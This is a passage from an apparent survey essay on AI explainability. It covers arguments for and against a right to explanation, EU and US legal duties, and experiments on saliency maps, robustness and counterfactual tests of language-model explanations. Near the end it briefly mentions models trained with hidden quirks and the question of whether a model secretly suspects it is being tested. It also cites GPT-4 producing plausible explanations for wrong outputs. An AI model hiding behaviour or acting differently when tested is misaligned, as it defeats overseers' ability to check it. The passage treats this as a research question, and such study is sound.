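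In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) grants for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but still argues for explanation. A model's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In an experiment Buijsman cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates using an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse, and put in less effort, than those whose system was right 75% of the time.

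This counts against judging a system by its accuracy alone, but it doesn't prove that explanations would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods improved people's decisions little or not at all in experiments, and suggests that this is because the methods didn't make anyone understand the systems. If so, the experiments are weak evidence about what real understanding would achieve. The results still give a bank little reason to rely on those methods.

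Buijsman's own proposal also gives the critics some support. One AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but leaves the final diagnosis to the doctor, who can explain it from the test results without understanding the system. A health insurer uses another system to approve straightforward claims automatically, while an employee examines the rest without AI assistance and can therefore explain every rejection. In both cases, people can explain the decisions that matter most, although the AI systems remain opaque. If such arrangements are good enough, explainability matters as a property of how an institution makes decisions, and the AI system itself may not need to be explainable.

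### Whether understanding a model is enough

Anyone can understand the loan rule completely, but whether it is fair depends on who has guarantors. Suppose 100 applicants from wealthy families and 100 from poorer families would all repay their loans. Half of each group have a stable income, and among the rest, applicants from wealthy families are three times as likely to have a guarantor.

| Applicants who would repay | Wealthy families | Poorer families |
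|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 50 | 50 |
| No stable income, but a guarantor | 30 | 10 |
| Neither, so the bank refuses them | 20 | 40 |

The false-positive rate is 20% for wealthy families and 40% for poorer ones. If guarantors were equally common in both groups, the two rates would be equal. The rule would be the same in either case, so nobody could discover the difference in rates by reading it.

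Because of cases like this, Leblanc warns that interpretability does not guarantee fairness. Leblanc extends the warning to privacy, since harmless-looking features may together reveal personal information. Leblanc also mentions Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line. The line alone doesn't show which dataset produced it, just as the loan rule alone doesn't show who the bank's applicants are.

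Leblanc's remedy is to combine interpretable models with explainability methods, which he takes to include calculating fairness statistics. This is a very broad use of the term "explainability". If explainability included fairness measures, it could hardly be a separate property from fairness.

The argument is less convincing for robustness. A reader who understands the loan rule can work out how robust it is to small changes in an application, although her understanding doesn't make it robust. This kind of robustness depends only on the rule and the changes allowed, so she needs no information about other applicants. To know whether the rule will still work in a recession, however, she would need to know whether people with stable incomes had begun to default.

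Understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it either. Babic and colleagues imagine an organ allocation system that is transparent and otherwise fair but lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. People who understood the system would rightly trust it less.

People can also explain what the loan rule leaves out. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that understanding a model's outputs may require a "socio-structural" explanation, which describes how society helped to produce them, and gives the example of a racially biased system for allocating healthcare. The fact that poorer families have fewer guarantors doesn't describe how the bank's rule works, but it helps to explain why the bank refuses so many reliable applicants from those families. The loan example therefore proves that explaining the model is not enough, but it doesn't prove the same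 of explanation in general. Explanation is even less help with some aspects of fairness. According to *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025), explanations of AI systems cannot address matters such as who holds power or how people frame the problem.

Fairness statistics alone are not enough either. The false-positive rates show that the bank refuses reliable applicants from poorer families twice as often, but a difference in incomes could have produced the same rates. Someone who knows the rule and sees that incomes are equal can trace the gap to the guarantors. The bank could then accept other evidence of reliability, such as a good record of paying rent.

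## Reasons to explain that do not depend on robustness or fairness

Suppose the bank has made that change, and its lending model is now accurate and robust, with equal error rates for rich and poor families. The bank still refuses some applicants, and one of them asks why. If the bank owes her an answer, explanations serve at least one purpose that measures of accuracy, robustness and fairness do not.

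Several philosophers argue that institutions often owe people an explanation of decisions about them, and in many places a bank has a legal duty to give one. The philosophers give different reasons, but in most of them the explanation is a means to something else, such as challenging the decision or planning what to do next.

### Planning, contesting and having a say

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions, whether a computer or a person makes the decision. It argues from cases like IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate teachers as part of an effort to improve its schools. The ratings influenced decisions about whom to dismiss, but the model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials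 could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

The argument uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view of a right as a limit on the discretion of individuals or institutions. To justify such a limit, one has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes. Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to plan around an institution's rules, get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected, and influence the rules themselves. These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.

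An excellent model would weaken only part of this case. Correcting mistakes becomes less important as a model makes fewer of them, although an applicant can't tell from a low error rate whether the decision about her is wrong. Even if the bank's model never made mistakes, she couldn't plan without knowing what its decisions depend on, because she couldn't tell whether to find a guarantor, change jobs or give up. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* raises a similar concern that opaque algorithms can leave people less able to shape their own lives. Accuracy also doesn't replace a say in the rules, because someone may accept that a feature predicts default and still object to the bank using it.

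Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, as US agencies do when they propose a regulation and invite comments. A causal explanation describes what people would generally have to do to succeed under the rule. A bank would describe what makes borrowers repay, not which changes to an application form would alter the output. This avoids the problem that Haufe and colleagues found with counterfactuals, where the recommended change can raise an applicant's score without making her more likely to repay.

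Little of this requires looking inside a model. The causal part is social science about borrowers, and for the rule itself Vredenburgh accepts an approximate, high-level description of how inputs relate to outputs. The argument therefore supports a duty on banks more directly than explainability as a feature of models.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing, though it may be easier to provide than an explanation, would not serve most applicants as well. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely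 to know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is probably a poor sign of it.

The drawbacks of explanations are harder to deal with. A simple explanation may be too inaccurate to act on, while an accurate one may be too complicated. The bank could tailor each explanation to the applicant, but *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a lender does not know which features a particular applicant could most easily change. To find out, the bank would have to collect far more information about her life. Showing her the whole model instead might overwhelm her.

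Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and giving people free access to experts who can help apply them. Welfare caseworkers in Indiana used to provide this help. After a pilot scheme automated eligibility decisions, claimants who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" had nobody to call about a missing signature.

Knowing a system's general rules can be enough to expose a mistake in an individual case. An Australian algorithm used to detect welfare fraud spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first six months and nothing in the next six appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was out of work and claiming benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

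A more serious objection concerns decisions for which nobody can state good rules in advance. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that explanations must be reliable and independently checkable if people are to use them for self-advocacy. These requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. An experienced recruiter, for example, might choose better people by judgement than by any criteria she could write down for others to check, and requiring a full explanation would then make her decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify one in particular cases.

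Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) are more sceptical. In *No right to an explanation*, they argue that in most cases a right to an explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or worse than other ways of getting what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on science. Vredenburgh's argument partly avoids this last objection because it also covers human bureaucracies.

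Both objections are strongest against a general right. They are weaker where the rule is easy to state, as it is at the bank, and the applicant wants to know what would get her a loan. A weaker duty may also be easier to defend. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) proposes a prima facie duty to make algorithms explicable in morally significant situations, meaning one that holds unless there are good reasons to override it. Under this duty, a hospital could be right to use an opaque diagnostic model because it is more accurate, but it would have a reason to choose an explainable model if one were equally accurate.

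Informed self-advocacy is separate from fairness as engineers measure it, though not from fairness as a moral ideal. Vredenburgh says that institutions need such self-advocacy to be fair and legitimate, so a critic could object that explanation serves fairness. Whether this is right depends on what fairness covers. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* distinguishes substantive fairness, which includes non-discrimination and accuracy, from procedural fairness, which includes due process and the right to an explanation. On this view, explanation is part of fairness. But comparing error rates does not measure procedural fairness, and the bank's model could have equal error rates even if no applicant ever learned why it refused her.

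### Respect for the person

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, argues that explanations are valuable in themselves as well as for their results, because unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. Colaner offers separate arguments from participation, knowledge and actualisation, and treats benefits such as trust and accountability as additional. Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, describes a similar idea, in which a clerk who refuses a customer a loan and explains why is treating the customer as a rational being and an equal.

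To separate respect from planning and contesting, imagine an applicant who can do neither. The refusal was correct, there is no appeal, and she is about to emigrate and will never apply again. Many people would still think it wrong for the bank to tell her only that the computer said no. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, find a similar idea in legal practice, where supreme courts give reasons for decisions that nobody can appeal. (Those reasons also allow the public to criticise the court, so respect may not be the only motive.)

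One could reply that dignity is what has value here, and that the explanation is only a way of respecting it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's game of "why" questions, asking why the explanation is good would lead to dignity, and the questions would stop there. A defender of Colaner could answer that giving reasons is part of treating someone with respect, not a cause of it, much as keeping a secret is part of being a loyal friend. The explanation would then not be "only a means", although its value would still depend on the relationship between the people involved.

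That dependence limits what the argument can establish about AI systems in general. A weather model could be completely opaque without dehumanising anyone. Even when a model is about people, explaining it may not address the ethical concern. Babic and colleagues discuss a model that predicts when patients will die. Explaining how it made a prediction would not settle whether doctors should tell the patient, nor would it make the news less disruptive to her life.

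It is also unclear whether an automatic explanation shows respect. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues ask whether something that isn't human can acknowledge human agency. The bank's employees can, but they need to understand the decision well enough to explain it honestly.

### Consideration and justification

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to start by asking for transparency. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates those duties. This counts against opaque systems. In their 2021 talk *What We Owe to Decision Subjects*, they distinguished evidential from moral consideration and held that the kind and degree of transparency a system needs depend on what people are owed in each context.

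For example, an applicant might send the bank a letter explaining that she missed two payments while she was in hospital. The loan officer may not know whether the model took the letter into account, so the officer needs to understand the decision at least as much as the applicant does.

The model's good record is little help with a case this unusual. Still, on this account the bank owes the applicant consideration. An explanation is a way to give that consideration or to check that it was given, and it is only sometimes necessary.

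Explanations can also help people judge whether a decision is justified, even though explaining a decision is different from justifying it. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who donates blood because he thinks he has an infection and knows that the blood service will test for it. This reason explains his donation, and his plan would work, but the donation isn't justified because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk. Still, people need to know John's reason before they can criticise it.

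*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) argues that people can often judge an automated decision without a complete account of the model, or even one that matches its internal calculations. Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves much more easily by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by studying its circuits. Officials describe their own decisions in similar terms, as when a judge explains a light sentence by saying she believes the offender is sorry. According to Zerilli, an explanation with roughly this structure is often enough to judge an automated decision, if it also tracks the system's behaviour.

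Suppose a neural network has learned the original loan rule. We could explain its decisions by saying that it treats a stable income or a guarantor as good evidence that someone will repay. This explanation correctly predicts the decision for all four kinds of applicant without describing the network's parameters. It also lets people ask whether a guarantor really is good evidence.

With a large model, it is harder to know whether a description matches the system's behaviour, because nobody can test every case. Babic and colleagues make a related complaint about LIME, whose local models are linear. A straight line can closely match a curve near one point but not everywhere, so the rule that LIME gives one applicant may be wrong for the next.

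If Zerilli is right, an explanation is a means of judging whether a decision is justified, which measures of accuracy, robustness and fairness cannot fully settle. A bank that refused every application whose reference number ended in 777 would treat rich and poor alike, and its overall accuracy would hardly suffer. The applicants refused for that reason would still have a legitimate complaint, but they could make it only if they knew the reason.

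### Scientific understanding

Scientists may want an explanation even when no decision is at stake. If a model predicted perfectly which patients would respond to a drug, doctors could use it with confidence, but biologists would still not know why the drug works only in some people. If understanding is good in itself, as Frankena's list of intrinsic goods suggests, an explanation would still be worth having.

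However, the biologist wants to understand the human body, and the model is a tool for studying it. An explanation of the model may not help, since a feature can contribute to a perfect prediction without being related to the outcome. This objection is weaker when the model itself is the object of study, as in research on how neural networks process language. Even then, the value of explainability comes from the understanding it makes possible, though not from robustness or fairness.

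Some systems may also be hard to understand in this way. Zerilli discusses the computational psychologist David Marr's 1977 suggestion that some phenomena depend on many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". No shorter account of such a phenomenon could be complete. Researchers who worked on neural networks in the 1980s therefore settled for partial explanations, such as altering a network to see what would happen or looking for clusters in its activity.

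### Explainability in official definitions

Official definitions differ on whether explainability is a property of an AI system. ISO/IEC says it is, whereas NIST defines it as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation. A person or a program produces that representation, and it can be separate from the system. NIST uses "interpretability" for the meaning of a system's output in the context of its intended purpose, so a credit score could be interpretable even if nobody could understand the model directly.

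The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats explainability as something people and organisations do, and does not define it as a property of the system. Its 2019 AI principles state that those who develop or operate AI systems should, where feasible and useful, provide plain information about the factors and logic behind an output so that the people affected can understand it. Developers and operators should also give people the information they need to challenge an output that harms them.

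The difference matters if the bank rewrites an incomprehensible refusal letter without changing its model. The bank has clearly improved by the OECD's standard, but under the ISO/IEC definition the system has improved only if the letter counts as part of it. These bodies chose their wording for practical use, so the word "property" in one definition is weak evidence that explainability is one.

### Legal duties to explain

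The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. Scholars argued for years over whether the law's wording created a right to explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in a recital, part of the law's non-binding introduction, but not in the binding articles.

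The EU Court of Justice largely settled whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's personal data. The customer has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which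 weighs the interests on both sides.

Because of the word "actually" in the ruling, a plausible story that did not describe what the agency had done would not satisfy the duty. The explanation must be faithful as well as understandable to the customer.

The EU's AI Act contains two further duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to produce information that helps explain its output. The article therefore doesn't clearly require every high-risk system to have that capacity.

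Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide them. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output.

Under the AI Act's original timetable, Articles 13 and 86 were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the delay would also apply to the rules for classifying them. In December 2026 the GDPR is therefore a firmer basis for an applicant's claim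 than either article.

American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit since the 1970s, long before banks used machine learning. They must give the applicant the specific "principal reasons" or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that her credit score was too low is not enough.

| Source of the duty | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The person it concerns | The procedure and principles it actually applied to her data |
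| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | How to interpret the output and use it properly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A person whom the decision significantly affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | The lender | An applicant whom it refuses | The principal reasons for the refusal |

These laws show that a duty to explain can exist separately from duties about accuracy, robustness and fairness. An American lender has to explain even its correct refusals, and proving that its model is fair does not exempt it. The AI Act covers accuracy and robustness in a separate article, and complying with that article does not remove the duties in Articles 13 and 86. Vredenburgh contrasts credit with American discrimination law, under which employers have to justify a hiring practice once there is statistical evidence against it. One warning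 sign is a hiring rate for a protected group that is less than four fifths of the highest group's. The explanation in hiring is a check on fairness, whereas a lender owes one whether or not anyone suspects unfairness. The laws do not prove that explanations have value for their own sake, because legislators may have wanted them for practical reasons, such as helping applicants correct errors.

The laws also do not show that all these duties depend on a single technical property. Suppose the bank requires either a stable income or a guarantor, and refuses an applicant who has neither. Its letter could truthfully give the lack of each as the principal reasons. The bank could send the same letter if it required both, although she would then need both rather than just one. A statement of how different data would have changed the result could distinguish the two rules. A letter without that statement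 might therefore satisfy the American duty but omit the information that the European court suggested. The provider of the bank's model could also give the bank excellent instructions without any applicant learning anything.

### Whether current methods can supply legal reasons

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that current explanation methods can serve the purposes for which the law requires reasons. They identify four such purposes. Having to give reasons makes people decide more carefully, and the reasons help others challenge the decision. Giving reasons also acknowledges that the people on both sides are capable of reasoning for themselves, and it strengthens an institution's authority by making its decisions easier to accept.

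The first purpose fails, they argue, because a model does not slow down or worry about its reputation when someone plans to explain its output. (They call the benefit of better decisions non-instrumental because giving reasons affects the decision itself. In the usual philosophical sense, though, value that comes from improving a decision is instrumental.)

They think the methods are also poorly suited to helping people challenge decisions. Post-hoc methods produce approximations that specialists can use as clues, but few applicants could make sense of a chart of feature scores. The bank also has an incentive to offer an ambiguous or misleading explanation, because its interests oppose the applicant's. An automated decision has no human decision-maker whose capacity to reason could be acknowledged, and it is doubtful whether a machine can acknowledge the applicant's.

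The remaining reason is authority, which current methods can strengthen too easily. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the language model GPT-4 generated reasonable-sounding explanations even for outputs that were wrong or nonsensical. Such explanations could make people accept a decision without giving them a good reason to. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes harm the people it is meant to protect more than it helps them, but they do not propose an alternative.

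These criticisms concern the methods of 2023, mainly post-hoc ones, so they don't apply to models that people can read directly. The claim about better decisions also seems too hasty, because a duty to give reasons can influence the people who choose and train a model, even though it can't make the model itself more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect the effect to be small and say it needs more study. A bank that has to explain every refusal has a motive to drop features it would be embarrassed to mention, and perhaps to choose a model whose reasons it can state.

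## Experiments on models and their explanations

In experiments on image classifiers, training a model to resist small changes to its input makes one kind of explanation much easier for people to read but barely changes other kinds, so robustness and the quality of explanations are worth measuring separately. Some explanations also look good even when they have almost nothing to do with the model.

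### Robust training and readable gradients

The usual way to make an image classifier robust is adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change to the pixels that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the changed image. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained some classifiers this way and others in the ordinary way, using handwritten digits, small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and larger photographs of animals.

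They then compared the models' gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect the error. A gradient can be displayed as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the strongest effect. The ordinary models' maps looked like noise, while the robust models' maps showed edges and other features that people would recognise.

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this happens because adversarial training teaches a model to ignore small changes that people also ignore. They illustrate the idea with an artificial task, similar to Tramèr and Boneh's, that has one strong feature and many weak ones. A model that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but small changes to all of them at once can bring its accuracy below 1%. A model that relies on the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without those changes. The more robust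 model is also easier for people to understand, because it relies on one feature instead of thousands.

Robust training also makes image counterfactuals more informative. When Tsipras and colleagues allowed larger changes to images than they had used in training, the altered images for robust models often looked like another class, while those for ordinary models still looked like noisy versions of the originals.

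The researchers called their work on gradients exploratory, and it relied on looking at pictures. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the effect instead. If x is an image and g is its saliency map, they define the alignment of the two as

|x · g| / ‖g‖,

where x · g means multiplying each pixel by the corresponding value in the map and adding up the results, and ‖g‖ is the overall size of the map. Alignment is high when the map resembles the image.

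For a linear model whose answer depends on whether a weighted sum of the pixels is above or below zero, the map is the list of weights. The alignment then equals the distance to the nearest image that gets a different answer, which is the model's robustness at x. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 3 and 4. For a model with weights 3 and 4, alignment and robustness are both (9 + 16)/5 = 5. For a model that uses only the first pixel, with weights 1 and 0, both are 3.

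Neural networks are not linear, so the two quantities can diverge. Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness by changing the penalty on steep gradients. The median alignment rose with the median robustness, both for handwritten digits, where it eventually levelled off, and for photographs. But within a single model trained on photographs, they saw no correlation between its robustness at an image and the alignment of that image's map. A more robust model may therefore have more readable maps on average, even though its robustness at a particular image does not predict how readable that image's map is.

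Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how well a map explains a classification. In pictures of digits, the black background has a value of zero, so whatever the map marks there adds nothing to x · g. A map that correctly shows that a gap on the left distinguishes a 3 from an 8 would have lower alignment, because marking the gap makes the map larger.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, later found the same readable gradients in models made robust without adversarial training. These models used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that the effect also works in reverse, since classifiers trained to have gradients that make sense to people became more robust.

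More robustness does not always make a model's gradients more readable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) finds readable gradients in models of intermediate robustness, but not in weakly or excessively robust ones. Excessively robust models also become less accurate. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims that robust models see like people are based mostly on pictures, and that a proper test would need human participants.

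### Other explanations of the same models

The studies of gradients don't show whether robust training improves explanations in general. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, applied nine feature attribution methods to 12 image networks. Two of their tests checked whether an explanation highlighted the area inside a box that people had drawn around the main object in each picture. Robust networks did better with the three gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with methods that use the network's last layers or methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

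Two further tests gave opposite results. One deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important, on the theory that a good explanation should make the model's confidence fall quickly. This test favoured robust networks. The other starts from a blank image and inserts the important pixels, and it favoured ordinary networks. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the networks' confidence. For one common design, average confidence was 0.89 after ordinary training and 0.56 after adversarial training, and both test scores correlate strongly with confidence. The scores therefore partly measure the network's confidence, which has little to do with the quality of the explanation.

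Two networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered images show more clearly that robustness can improve without explanations improving. They classified 69% and 74% of attacked images correctly, compared with 36% for a network of the same design trained only on altered images, but their explanations were no better than that network's. No network ranked first in all three of accuracy, robustness and explanation quality.

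The tests that use boxes also have a weakness, because they work only if the model bases its answer on the object. For the classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them, an accurate map would highlight the grass and fail the test, while a misleading map that highlighted the cow would pass.

Saliency maps can even change while a model's answers stay the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer an image generator, cites a 2021 proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. This works because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores for each class. Adding the same quantity to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity varies from image to image, the gradient of each score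 changes. Two models can therefore give identical answers, and so be equally accurate, robust and fair, while their saliency maps look completely different. A map based on the differences between scores would avoid this problem.

### Explanations that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change substantially.

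Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Maps from plain gradients and the simpler GradCAM method did change. Maps from integrated gradients, one of the methods covered by the impossibility theorem for attribution, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised much of the network. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, so a pixel that had counted for the answer might now count against it. Someone looking only at the brightness of each pixel would have missed this change.

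A second check randomises the labels on the training images. Networks trained this way memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a picture, as though the network had learned to recognise digits by their shape. Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that fail to an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. The outlines often match what people think is relevant, although the program uses no classifier and no training data.

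A developer who chose the best-looking explanation could therefore end up with an outline of the input. Meloux and colleagues later reported a version of the same problem, in which random networks had plausible explanations. For the same reason, a biased model's explanation can look unbiased.

Failing these checks is more informative than passing them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a new kind of image model that produces its own maps, reports that the maps changed a great deal after the weights were randomised and takes this to suggest that they highlight what the model really sees. But random noise generated from the weights would also pass, so a map could depend on the weights and still be wrong about what the model uses.

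Whether an explanation method fails a sanity check can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check because its maps focused on the relevant object for a trained network but not for a random one. When an image contains only one object, an outline of the image and a correct explanation may look much the same, so the original check could not easily distinguish them. The 2018 result still shows that looking at a map is not enough to judge an explanation, but it does not prove that Guided Backpropagation is useless for every task.

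### When explanation methods disagree

If nobody knows the correct explanation, one could compare several explanation methods and trust what they agree on. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, develop this idea into two criteria. The first, explanatory robustness, requires different methods with the same goal to give the same explanation of the same model or decision. Their explanations must also change when the model or decision changes, since methods that always agree may be producing explanations that don't depend on what they are meant to explain.

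The second criterion, explanation method robustness, applies to each method separately. A method should give similar explanations of similar cases and different explanations of different ones. If z and z′ are two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, and E(z) is the explanation of z, the first half requires that

if distance(z, z′) < ε, then distance(E(z), E(z′)) < δ.

The tolerances ε and δ depend on the context. This definition has the same form as the definition of model robustness, but a robust model can have unstable explanations, and a model that is not robust can have stable ones.

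Schuster and Boge use other researchers' experiments to show that popular methods have failed each requirement. In some studies, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed. In another, adding a constant to the input data changed several saliency maps although the network's predictions stayed the same. Rudin showed nearly identical maps for two different predictions. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, some maps changed little when the network's weights were randomised, so they also failed to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

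Agreement between explanation methods would be reassuring if the methods were likely to make different mistakes. Schuster and Boge cite the biologist Richard Levins's remark that "truth is the intersection of independent lies", but many explanation methods are not independent, because they rely on the same gradients or the same way of removing a feature. Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can still be wrong, and leave future experiments to test how strongly meeting their criteria correlates with being right.

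Disagreement between explanations does not always mean that one is wrong either. Deleting one feature at a time and calculating Shapley values gave different scores for the same loan approval, but both were correct answers to different questions. Requiring methods to share a goal excludes such comparisons only if the goal is defined more precisely than "explaining this decision".

### Counterfactual simulatability

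Language models can describe their own reasoning in fluent sentences, so judging explanations by their looks is even riskier than with images. A better test is counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one output helps someone predict the model's outputs on related, altered inputs. A typical test goes as follows:

1. Researchers give the model a question and record its answer and its explanation.
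2. They write an altered version of the question.
3. A person or another language model sees the original question and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the altered version.
4. The same predictor, or a similar one, makes the prediction with the explanation as well.
5. The researchers run the model on the altered version and compare both predictions with its actual answer.

The difference in accuracy between the two predictions measures how much the explanation helped. For example, if the bank tells an applicant that her stable income was enough, she can correctly predict that losing her guarantor would not change the decision.

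This test measures how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's behaviour under the kinds of change that the researchers try. An explanation could pass for those changes and fail for others. A bad model can do well on the test if its explanations reveal what is wrong with it, so the test measures something separate from accuracy, robustness and fairness.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to naturally occurring behaviour, using an automated system called CHIVE. The system collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour in the responses. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

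In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses for the numbers a short computer program could produce. The names of two variables in the program, "max" and "min", had led to this mistake. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activity: the sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders described earlier, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It either saw only the conversation or could also consult one of the tools up to five times. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if it changed the behaviour's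 frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it only if the difference was at most 15.

None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it still held after another AI model tried overnight to find better ways of using the tools. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Three of the four researchers had helped to develop that tool, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

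The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an AI agent to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such quirks are easy to spot because they show up as concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. In their own test, the cause was usually in the prompt, which the predictor already had. The tools might still help with questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model secretly suspected it was being tested. But nobody can check the tools' answers to those questions, so their failure on questions that can be checked is a reason to doubt them.

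### Language models that explain themselves

A model can also propose the counterfactual itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, with one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model to check whether the answer changed.

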